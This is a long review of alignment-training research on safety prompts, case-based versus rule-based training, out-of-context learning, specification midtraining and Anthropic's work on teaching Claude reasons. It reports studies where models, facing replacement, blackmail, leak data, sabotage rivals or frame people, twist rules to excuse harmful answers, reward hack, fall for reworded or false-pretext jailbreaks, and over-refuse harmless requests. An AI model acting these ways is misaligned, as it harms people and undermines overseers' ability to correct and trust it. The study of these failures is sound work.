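The same thing can happen when no prompt contains any cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave three small Qwen3 models safety prompts of different lengths. For the smallest model, a one-sentence reminder raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 65.7% to 77.9%, but it also raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 12.5%. Listing 21 hazard categories, or adding rules retrieved for each request, made the models safer still, but they then tended to match harmless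 questions to prohibited categories that didn't apply.

So Jin and colleagues' short prompt may do better on harmless requests partly because it is short. The two studies agree less on harmful requests. Longer rules made the Qwen3 models and Deepthought-8B safer, but made Llama 3 8B less safe. Like Deepthought-8B, the Qwen3 models can reason before answering, which again suggests that the benefit of a long policy depends on how well the model can reason about it.

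### Fine-tuning on 500 examples

Jin and colleagues next used the guidance in training. They had Llama 3 8B and Deepthought-8B answer harmful requests with a prompt containing either the rules for the relevant category or the short rules and cases. They then removed the guidance and fine-tuned each model on 500 of its own analyses and answers. They trained a third version only to reply "I am sorry, but I cannot comply with the request." The table shows harm scores with no safety prompt at test time.

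| Training | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, reworded | Llama 3 8B, false pretext | Deepthought, direct | Deepthought, reworded | Deepthought, false pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 38.41 | 16.49 | 7.02 | 69.31 | 40.30 |
| Reasoning from rules | 0.87 | 33.91 | 13.58 | 2.12 | 67.53 | 28.93 |
| Reasoning from cases | 0.32 | 27.52 | 10.59 | 0.32 | 65.97 | 24.56 |
| Bare refusals | 0.00 | 32.02 | 7.98 | 0.00 | 43.13 | 4.95 |

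Training on reasoning from cases again beat training on reasoning from rules in every column, and it reduced helpfulness on harmless requests by less. But training on bare refusals gave the lowest harm score in five of the six columns. Those models also refused harmless requests indiscriminately, so a low harm score means little by itself.

Because bare refusals also lowered the harm score, the comparison of rules and cases is harder to interpret. Some of the training examples that the models wrote with the cases prompt contained a refusal but no real reasoning. One example, about hiding a camera to spy on a roommate, has a stock refusal where the analysis should be. These examples may have lowered the harm score as bare refusals did. GPT-4o filtered the examples written from rules more strictly, keeping only those whose reasoning correctly covered all the relevant policy.

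Only 603 of Llama 3 8B's 5,509 attempts to reason from the rules passed that filter. More than half of those were about privacy, and one concerned weapons of mass destruction. Jin and colleagues took at most 50 from each category and reached 500 by sampling with repetition, so the set contained at most 257 different requests. For Deepthought-8B, 42% of the examples passed. Llama's low pass rate supports the view that small models reason badly about long rules, but it also means that its training set was less varied than 500 examples suggests.

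### The proposed method

Even the models trained on cases refused somewhat more harmless requests than before. Jin and colleagues therefore replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in a method they call CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment). The model receives a harmful request with the short rules and relevant cases, then writes an analysis and an answer. Its reward r is

- −1 if it complies
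- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning
- 1 if it refuses after some reasoning

The training subtracts a running average from the reward, then maximizes the average of

r − β × D(new model ‖ original model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the original. The weight β, set at 0.01, controls how much drift costs. This penalty matters because every training request is harmful. Without it, a model could earn full marks by learning to refuse everything with a reason attached.

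The next table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests that each model helped with and the percentage of harmless ones that it answered.

| Model | Training | Reworded | False pretext | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 88.0 |
| | Fine-tuning on cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 85.2 |
| | CADA | 20.4 | 8.1 | 89.1 |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 84.0 | 48.7 | 88.8 |
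| | Fine-tuning on cases | 78.6 | 31.1 | 86.6 |
| | CADA | 76.2 | 23.0 | 91.2 |

CADA more than halved Llama's failures on disguised requests without making it refuse more harmless ones, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. The improvement on harmless requests was small, about three of the 250 for Llama. Deepthought-8B still helped with three-quarters of the reworded requests, so the method is far from making it safe.

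These results are weak evidence about the effect of the cases themselves. The January version of the paper has no comparison model trained on the long rules with the same reinforcement learning, so the improvement over fine-tuning could come entirely from the reward and the penalty. The reward also checks only that some reasoning is present, not whether the model used the cases.

Wang and colleagues reached a better balance on a different model without any cases. They trained Qwen3-4B to decide when to look up a safety rule and rewarded it for helping with harmless requests that sound sensitive. The trained model gave safe answers to 98.9% of harmful requests. It wrongly refused 6.0% of harmless ones, the same rate as before training. A version fine-tuned on reasoning that cites safety rules gave safe answers to 90.2% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 22.0% of harmless ones. The same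 safety classifier supplied the training rewards and graded the tests, which probably makes the result look better than it is. Still, the result suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on whether training includes harmless requests.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

Jin and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared their prompts. The one with cases also had much shorter rules, so their design covers only two of the four possible combinations:

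| | Without cases | With cases |
|---|---|---|
| Long rules | Their rules prompt | Missing |
| Short rules | Missing | Their cases prompt |

The researchers could also test the two missing prompts, short rules alone and long rules with cases, on the same models and requests. If short rules alone did as well as short rules with cases, the benefit would come from brevity. If cases helped the long rules as much as the short ones, they would be useful with rules of any length.

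A clean test would also give the long and short prompts the same instruction. The long one told models to cite the policy, while the short one told them to reflect on norms and laws. Both versions would need the same exceptions, which they did not have in Beno's main comparison. In training, both sets of examples should pass the same filter and include harmless requests.

Readers also need to see the cases, but the January version includes none of them and doesn't give their number. Jin and colleagues promised to put the data in their code repository, but in August 2026 it was still a placeholder. It is unclear how they chose cases for the prompt test, where the hazard category was supposed to be unknown.

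The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Llama 3 and Deepthought-8B date from 2024, and two of the three models have only 8 billion weights. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for much stronger reasoning models, which Jin and colleagues didn't test. Their results support using short guidance with small open models, but are weak evidence that current leading models also do better with precedents than with detailed rules.

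### Which similarities should count

Even if cases clearly worked better than detailed rules, it would still be unclear how a model gets from old cases to a new one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) takes up this problem, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so precedents can't by themselves determine which similarities matter.

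Suppose a precedent allows the instructor's attack on the course website. A hobbyist then asks for the same attack on a website running at home, and another instructor asks for it on the college's live website. The hobbyist has the same kind of target as in the precedent, and the second instructor is the same kind of person. Like the marketplace's four listings, the precedent doesn't settle either request.

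Pairs of cases that differ in one fact can show a model whether that fact matters. If the developer adds a refused case that is identical to the original except that the target is the college's live website, the model can infer that the target matters. An allowed case that differs from the original only in that a hobbyist is asking shows that the requester's job doesn't matter. Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed building a collection of such cases. Experts say which facts would change their decision, such as the age of an internet service's users, and a language model writes versions of a case that differ only in one of those facts. If people decide differently when the users are adults, a model can learn that age matters.

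Caputo, who has since begun working with that team, sees two weaknesses in this approach. The experts choose which facts to vary, so the collection can reveal only distinctions they already had in mind. And showing every relevant distinction through examples would require cases covering almost the whole range of possible situations, which is not feasible.

The second objection is strongest when facts matter in combination. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 situations, but changing one fact at a time takes only 11 cases, a starting case and one variation per fact. Those 11 are enough if each fact has a separate effect. They would miss a policy that refuses reusable attack code to an anonymous user but allows it for an instructor, and allows the anonymous user code that works only on a practice site. However, a model already has some idea that the owner of a website matters more than its color,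 so developers need pairs of cases mainly where the model's assumptions are wrong.

Evidence from training on such pairs is mixed, since they helped PolicyShiftGuard's larger model with new policies but didn't help Certo with real rules.

Caputo doesn't think general rules solve the problem either. A principle such as "do what is good for humanity" leaves the interpretation to the model, as does Jin and colleagues' "reflect well on social norms". Caputo proposes that members of the public choose principles and then decide sample cases to show what they mean by them.

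A developer who can write the pair about the college's live website already knows that the target matters and could add that to the rule. Pairs are more useful where people agree on the decisions but not on the reasons, which Sunstein considers common in law. A model trained on those decisions would have to supply a reason that people never agreed on.

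## Training on a description of the rule or on demonstrations of it

A developer who can explain the reason for a policy can train the model on that explanation instead of on examples, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the explanation.

Suppose a marketplace fine-tunes a model on hundreds of documents about its rule against blades made to be carried. Training adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts each next word, and soon it can complete "We block blades made to be". None of the documents presents a listing and asks for a decision. A person who knew the rule would apply it to a pocket knife without further teaching, and a model might too. But training is judged by how well the model predicts the documents, so it would count as a success even if the model then allowed every knife.

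Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, express the difference as two losses, which are quantities that training tries to make small. Let s be an instruction, c a context that points to it (such as its name), x an input and y the right output for that input. The declarative loss is

−log p(s | c)

and the execution loss is

−log p(y | c, x)

The declarative loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the text of the instruction, and the execution loss is low when it assigns high probability to the correct output. The execution loss doesn't include the text of the instruction, so a model that wasn't trained on examples of the instruction being carried out can produce the correct output only by using what it stored while learning the text.

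Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the model's context window, which holds the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it answers correctly without first writing down the year, it has combined two facts inside its weights. A model that blocks a pocket knife because of a rule that appeared only in its training data has done something similar.

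### A small early effect

In December 2023, such text appeared to have a real but tiny effect on behavior. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on chats in which the assistant refused every medical question about a body part but gave advice about broken objects, such as a chair. The training data also included statements that chatbots should answer questions about certain body parts that the chats left out. These statements conflicted with the pattern of refusals in the chats. Other statements called for refusing questions about certain objects.

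On average, the statements shifted the log-odds of answering by 0.58 in the stated direction. That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% chance of answering to just under 2%. (Meinke and Evans give 3%, but that would take a shift of about 1.1.)

They also trained models to write short profiles of teachers. In the example profiles, most teachers from European countries were men. Separate statements said that nearly all teachers in one country missing from the examples, such as Italy, were women. These statements again moved the models' predictions slightly. The shift was 0.31 for a version of GPT-3 with 0.4 billion weights and only 0.52 for one with 175 billion. A weaker shift remained when the test named a country's capital instead of the country, so the models weren't only matching words.

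In both tasks the demonstrations conflicted with the statements, which makes this a hard test. The models also had little reason to treat the statements as a guide to their own behavior. Meinke and Evans tried adding statements that agreed with the demonstrations, so that a model could learn that the two go together. This raised the shift to 0.64 for the largest GPT-3 but lowered it to 0.42 in the medical task, a change well within the margin of error.

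### Two orders of training

Cook and colleagues built their method around that link between text and behavior. Their main test uses short Python functions with invented names. One of them, Blaankle, doubles a number and removes any minus sign, so Blaankle of −3 is 6. No model could have learned this beforehand, and all the models scored zero before training.

The researchers gave the models both the code and 30 worked examples for each of 100 practice functions. For another 100 test functions, the models saw only the code. They then had to compute the test functions' outputs without the code in the prompt. Cook and colleagues compared two orders of training:

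| Order | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and worked examples for the practice functions | Code alone for the test functions |
| Retroactive | Code alone for all the functions | Worked examples for the practice functions |

In the proactive order, the model first learns how code relates to outputs in general, so that reading new code can change what the model computes. In the retroactive order, the model reads all the code first, and practice on some functions is supposed to let it use the rest of what it read.

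After both proactive stages, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B got 37% of the test outputs right, but either stage alone helped little or not at all. To get this benefit, the model had to both read the test code and practice turning code into outputs on other functions.

The retroactive order worked better when the second stage used reinforcement learning than when the model trained on finished solutions, which it tended to memorize at first. On real programming problems from the website LeetCode, where the models already had some skill, the retroactive order did about as well as practice alone, so reading the test solutions seems to have added nothing. The proactive order still gave the best results on these problems.

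The order matters partly because it can reduce the amount of training needed. When Cook and colleagues mixed everything into one stage for Llama 3.1 8B, the model did worse than with the proactive order, but it nearly caught up as they repeated the test code more often. They suggest that the early repetitions are wasted because the model hasn't yet learned how code relates to outputs.

They also tried the method on 200 artificial grammars, which specify features such as whether the verb comes before the object. For half of the grammars, the models saw the rules but no example sentences. After a single stage, the models' sentences obeyed these grammars about as often as random strings of words did. After both proactive stages, the models followed the grammars far more often, without writing out any reasoning first. The method therefore isn't limited to code, although a grammar is just as exact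 as a program.

### One instruction against a hundred demonstrations

Cook and colleagues put Qwen3-14B through the first proactive stage, then trained it on either the code of the test functions or worked examples of them. Training on a function's code once per pass through the data worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of that function, and sometimes better.

The first stage used 3,000 worked examples, 30 for each of 100 functions, before the model could learn anything from a single instruction. That much training is worthwhile for teaching hundreds of rules but not for teaching one. The average of 37% suggests that neither method taught the functions reliably. Models executed the functions more reliably when the code was in the prompt. Larger models did better, so current ones might narrow that difference.

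Another weakness of demonstrations is that they tend to be lopsided. Cook and colleagues tested this with three invented ciphers based on old ones such as the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To imitate the web, where a shift of 13 is especially common, they made some shifts much more common than others in the training examples. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o did worse when the shift changed.

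GPT-4o did not show this bias when it practiced on LeetCode problems and then read the ciphers' code. The shift in the code is a number to fill in, so no value is special, whereas many examples with a shift of 13 teach the model little about a shift of 8. Training on both the code and the lopsided examples gave the best results. This is encouraging for anyone with a lopsided file of past decisions, such as a marketplace that has judged thousands of kitchen knives and hardly any garden shears. The written rule can cover the shears, and the past decisions give the model practice in applying it.

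Cook and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions from code into ordinary English, so that Blaankle became a process that doubles a value and returns the absolute value of the result. Models learned less from the English versions than from code, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that English is vaguer and wordier, or that models have had more practice reasoning from code. The Blaankle description is clear, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation, but an English description of several nested loops would be hard for anyone to follow.

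Whatever the format, the method also depended on introducing each instruction in varied ways. The researchers wrote 20 different lead-ins for each dataset.

### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Putting the rule in the prompt makes the model's task easier. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect for facts in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of documents either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated one another. Most of the documents used nonsense words, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

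Some tests reversed a statement, so after "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model should prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite. Others required combining two statements, such as concluding that all troff are yomp because all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. Applying a policy takes the same kind of step when one paragraph classes pocket knives as carried blades and another blocks carried blades.

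The model generally drew these conclusions better from the prompt. The difference was largest on a set of invented celebrities. A training document might name Daphne Barrington and then describe her as the director of a film, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model almost always answered correctly when the documents were in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on them. That is worse than guessing, partly because of how the test was designed. The fine-tuned model always picked a name that had followed a description somewhere in its training data, and the correct names never had.

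The gap was smaller on a richer set of documents about 110 invented categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported the same answer. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, putting them in the prompt hardly helped either. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning, including the test with combined statements. The advantage of the prompt therefore depends on how well the model can use a long one.

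Lampinen and colleagues then put the documents in a model's prompt, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added its answers to the fine-tuning set. This closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting, and in many cases fine-tuning did better. *New News* (2025) compares several kinds of practice material that a model can write for itself after reading a piece of news. Questions with answers worked best. For the marketplace, such material would include sentences like "A pocket knife is therefore blocked", which is nearly a demonstration.

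### What practice on one kind of question leaves out

A model can learn to apply a rule by training on its own practice answers and still be unable to use it in a new way. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, invented two formulas for a fictional battery and wrote them on a rule sheet. A model with 2 billion weights answered practice questions with the sheet in its prompt. Xu then removed the sheet, fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, and tested it.

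Before this training, the model got 98.3% of a set of new questions right with the sheet in its prompt, and none of the ordinary ones without it. After training, it got 87.5% of the ordinary questions right without the sheet. But it scored 58.3% on questions that required applying the same formula twice in a row.

Another version of the model learned from answers it had written with both the sheet and a worked solution in view. It also scored 87.5% on the ordinary questions, but only 23.6% on the two-step ones. Testing only on questions like those in training would have missed this difference between the two versions. The size of the gap is uncertain. It was 24 points on a different set of two-step questions, and it fell to 15 when Xu repeated the process with newly written practice answers.

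Xu also fine-tuned a model with the sheet left in the prompt, and it scored zero once the sheet was removed. *New News* reports the same effect and calls it contextual shadowing. A likely explanation is that a model that can read the rule in its prompt can already predict the answer, so training does little to store the rule in the weights. OpenAI's deliberative alignment avoids this by deleting the policy from the prompts before fine-tuning.

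The trained model was also worse than the original at noticing when the sheet didn't apply. Twelve questions asked about a part of the battery for which the sheet gave no formula, so the right answer was that the value couldn't be determined. The original model said so on four of them and the trained model on none. The sample is small, but a moderation model with the same habit would apply its rules to cases they don't cover.

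### Descriptions as preparation for demonstrations

Training on a description can make later training on demonstrations more effective, even when the description alone doesn't change the model's behavior. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on questions and answers describing three invented chatbots. One of them, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels, but the descriptions contained no sample of its speech.

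The researchers then trained this model and an unmodified GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of words began with a vowel, without mentioning Axolotl. The first model reached 50% after four rounds, while the unmodified one needed all seven. The first model also became more likely to give its name as Axolotl, which suggests that it had connected the replies with the description. This tendency faded in later rounds.

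The evidence is limited, because Axolotl was the only chatbot that suited this test and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no benefit. Training on the descriptions had also made the models' answers shorter, and Imran and colleagues don't know how that affected the results.

Training on a description doesn't always have the effect the developer intends. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find the flaws. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but they didn't work.

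### From exact functions to vague policies

The closest test on real policies comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company that polices risky accounts under about a hundred written policies. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn these policies into a large body of training text, with explanations, boundary cases and reasoned decisions about accounts. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on this text and then fine-tuned it on 40,989 labeled accounts.

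After training on the rule's text alone, the model had learned the wording but couldn't classify accounts at all. Instead of a verdict, it gave responses such as the policy code "P-0".

The text did help once the model had also trained on labeled accounts. Wu and colleagues measured the share of risky accounts a model can flag while keeping at least 95% of its flags correct. This share was 56.2% after training on the labels alone and 71.3% after training on both the labels and the text, or about 90 more of the 596 risky accounts in the test. Text about online fraud that didn't include the company's policies gave no improvement, so the gain came from the policies themselves. But overall accuracy hardly changed, and on a second test with equal numbers of each type of account the gain was only 1.4 points.

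The policy also stayed in the prompt throughout. When the researchers shortened it by 13%, removing repetition but keeping every rule, the 71.3% result fell to 66.9%. They didn't test the model without the policy in the prompt, so the study shows that training can add to the prompt, but not whether it can replace it. Because retraining for every change is expensive, the company trained the model only on reasoning that changes slowly, such as why a certain behavior is fraud, and handles changes in strictness mostly by adjusting thresholds.

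So the need for both text and practice seems to carry over from invented functions to real policies, but real policies are less precise. The researchers could compute the right output of a function for every input from its code. For example, Blaankle of −3 is 6. "Block weapons" doesn't specify whether a pocket knife counts, so someone has to decide that case before it can serve as practice or as a test question.

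The name Blaankle also means nothing to a model before training, whereas "weapon" already has a meaning. In the codebook experiments, models often kept a word's usual meaning even when the prompt defined it differently. A definition stored in the weights would probably be less effective at overriding that meaning, given how little the statements in Meinke and Evans's experiments affected the models. Cook and colleagues' experiments don't test this because their functions had no usual meaning to override.

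Having a model expand its own training data is also less reliable when the rule is vague. The reversals and combinations that Lampinen and colleagues wanted follow logically from the documents, so a careful model can get them right. But "block weapons" doesn't settle whether to block a pocket knife, so a model listing the rule's consequences has to guess. Fine-tuning on that list would train the model to follow its guess as if the marketplace had made the decision. Reviewers would need to check at least the guessed entries.

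Cook and colleagues suggest translating ordinary language into a more structured form, such as pseudocode, before training. That would help with a policy full of nested exceptions, but it wouldn't settle what counts as a weapon.

A developer can still test whether training has taught a model a vague rule by comparing the trained model's decisions on borderline listings, without the rule in its prompt, with the original model's decisions with the rule in its prompt. If these agree much more often than the original model's decisions with and without the rule do, the training has probably conveyed what the rule's text conveys, even if reviewers would disagree with both models on some listings. Fixing those mistakes would take a clearer rule or a decided case, not more training on the same text.

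## Demonstrations with and without the reasons behind them

A developer can also give the reason for each decided case. The marketplace could train a model to block pocket knives and give no reason, or it could add that people carry them into schools and concerts. From that reason, the model could also infer that garden shears are allowed, since people don't carry them to such places. Several experiments from 2026 test whether reasons help models in this way. In some, the model reads the reasons in documents before it sees any demonstrations, and in others the demonstrations include them.

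### One set of cheese preferences, two explanations

In the simplest of these experiments, from *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chats in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The chats don't include the reasons for these preferences. The assistant might value cheap, widely available things, or American things, or it might just like those cheeses.

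The researchers first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences. One copy's documents said the assistant cares about affordability, and the other's said it is attached to America. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its fine-tuning on demonstrations. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

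The first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats covered none of these subjects. Models given the documents without the cheese chats shifted in the same directions, but less.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and got weaker results. Documents praising America may make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever sees a cheese chat, so they measured how much more the documents did when the chats followed:

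(documents and chats − chats only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose the documents raise the share of cheap choices by 10 points without the chats (from 50% to 60%) and by 23 points with them (from 52% to 75%). The difference between these increases is 13 points, or .13. The table shows Baines and colleagues' results.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −.040 | +.160 |
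| Gemma | +.115 | +.043 |
| OLMo | −.008 | +.092 |
| Qwen | −.025 | +.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +.199 | +.010 |
| Granite | +.084 | +.062 |

Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, Gemma's .043 is borderline, and the other five could be zero. Llama, the family Li and colleagues used, showed the effect for America but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so some of the inconsistency may come from how they ran the experiments. Still, a developer couldn't count on the effect appearing in a new model.

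They found a much stronger effect in a world they invented, where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The charter ranks crews by things like skill and how few voyages they have had that year, and never mentions price. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest.

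When the charter and the price later favored different crews, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion weights, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after the charter documents and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the price documents. The charter and the ports were invented for the experiment, so the model had few old associations to overcome. *Shallow Beliefs* also reports that documents steered later training when they created a new association, but not when they had to override an old one.

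The effect was fragile, however. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones where the clerk picked the cheapest crew instead of the one the charter called for. The model that had read the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time. After the opposite replacement, the other model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

This is less surprising than it may seem from the 2% figure. The other 98% of the assignments fitted both motives equally well, like the marketplace's four original listings, so only the replacements could distinguish the two motives. All 164 replacements fitted the same motive, and a careful human trainee might also have concluded that price comes first. Still, the result shows that a developer can't rely on documents to outweigh a few demonstrations that imply a different motive.

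### An agent about to lose its job

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The test is far from the training distribution, because the demonstrations were ordinary chats with a single question and answer.

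The documents discussed a specification, or written policy for the model's conduct, on self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't excuse harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions, in percent. The figures in brackets are from Baines and colleagues, who retested the released models.

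| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68 (67) | 54 (51) |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48 (48) | 14 (14) |
| Documents, then the same demonstrations | 5 (3) | 7 (11) |

The demonstrations in the second row, like those in deliberative alignment, already included reasoning about the policy. They produced most of the improvement in Qwen3, and the documents added 7 points in the original results or 3 in the repeat. In Qwen2.5, the documents produced most of the improvement.

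Documents may mainly reduce the number of demonstrations a developer needs. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do as well as it did without them, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer. With as many as 80,000 demonstrations, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful actions without any documents, so the test was too easy to show whether documents still helped.

Baines and colleagues also tested the combination of documents and demonstrations after rewriting some of the demonstrated answers to violate the specification. With 2% of the answers reversed, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. With 20% reversed, it reached 67%, its rate before any of this training. Without the documents, reversing 2% raised it to 65%. Qwen3 was more robust and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the answers were reversed.

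Here only 2% of the answers were reversed and the rest followed the specification, so this is better evidence of fragility than the trading voyages. The documents gave real protection, but a company with a few bad examples among its training chats would still lose much of the benefit.

### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

These experiments compare having documents with having none, so they don't show whether the reasons in the documents matter. Li and colleagues tested that by writing three specifications around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. The amount of training was the same for all three.

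Both longer versions reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. The two versions differed more in how often the models twisted a rule to excuse a harmful action, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

Explaining the reason for a rule could help a model apply it to cases the rule doesn't mention. Suppose an agent has a rule to protect the company's interests. The agent might argue that its replacement would harm the company, so leaking a file to stop the replacement follows the rule. A subrule against leaking files would block that argument but not a similar one for blackmail. An explanation that people need to be able to correct an AI that has misjudged the company's interests would block both.

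Although the reasons and the subrules were equally long, the reasons may have contained more information about the test situations, much as Beno's examples contained more of the policy than the one-sentence definitions did. On Qwen3, the two longer versions were also only 2 points apart.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that reasons made little difference. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning, using three constitutions with the same five rules. The rules were to avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer six listed cheeses to six others.

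One constitution gave no reasons for its rules. Another said that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived four of its rules from a fifth, about America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The model trained on this version cited benefits to America when asked to explain its choices, so it had learned the reasons. But the three models scored about the same on tests of honesty, misconduct and ability.

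The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm by answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. All three learned to do so, and by the end of this training they gave harmful answers about as often as a gpt-oss-20b that had never trained on a constitution.

They also made excuses in 92% of their harmful answers, arguing in their reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without a constitution did so in 34%, since it often gave no justification at all in its reasoning. The model with reasons made excuses about as often as the other two.

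This seems to contradict the drop in policy misuse, but the reasons were of different kinds. Concern for America's reputation may be a motive for avoiding harm, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a shiv counts as serious harm. The explanations in Li and colleagues' specification dealt with the temptations the agent would face. Reasons may therefore help mostly when they show how to apply a rule. None of these experiments tests that directly, and Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution. They also rewarded rule-breaking, which is a much harsher test than just giving a model the opportunity to break rules.

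One of their results does fit this explanation. None of the five rules concerned being replaced, and on the email-agent test the first two models behaved somewhat worse than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the one with the American reasons did about as well as the original. So these three constitutions didn't improve conduct on a matter they left out. In an experiment described below, documents about Anthropic's own constitution, combined with stories, did improve conduct on a matter they left out.

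### Refusing a temptation and explaining why

A demonstration can also include the reasons behind it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such demonstrations to counter the same kind of misconduct in its own models. Three test scenarios gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame a person for a crime. Before the extra training, it did so 22% of the time on average.

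Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant always turned down similar temptations. This lowered its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses using an instruction that they deleted before training. The best instruction told the assistant to weigh its role carefully, to oppose deception, and to speak up against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

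Two sample transcripts show how the responses differ. In the transcript without the instruction, an assistant that diagnoses boat repairs has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It lists the rival's dangerous failures at length, then refuses to sabotage it in a couple of sentences. In the one with the instruction, an assistant has a chance to falsify performance data. It sets out its obligations, says the measure is unfair, and plans to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels.

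Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, because both sets of transcripts show refusals. The comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that how an assistant refuses matters. The instruction added ethical reasoning, but it also changed the tone and what the assistant did after refusing. The first kind of transcript may even do some harm, since the assistant makes the case for sabotage before refusing.

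### Advice instead of temptation

Training on temptations like those in the test might also improve the test result without improving behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on transcripts of such temptations and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

So the team built a training set in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one conversation, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a number and says the decision belongs to the grid's operators and leaders. It asks what caused the earlier failure and suggests letting the defenses act alone only where the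 effects are small and easy to reverse.

Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of temptation transcripts, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior.

Length clearly wasn't what made the difference, and neither was resemblance to the test. What did matter shows up in how the researchers made the data:

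1. Claude drafted a scenario and then revised it.
2. Claude wrote a response under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution.
3. A fresh copy of Claude received the conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it as closely as possible.

Skipping the revision of the scenarios raised the misconduct rate to 2%, which could be chance. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, only slightly below the 22% before training. The drafts already came from a model that had been told to follow the constitution, so the instruction alone achieved little. This is odd, because an instruction alone had brought the rate to 3% on the temptation transcripts.

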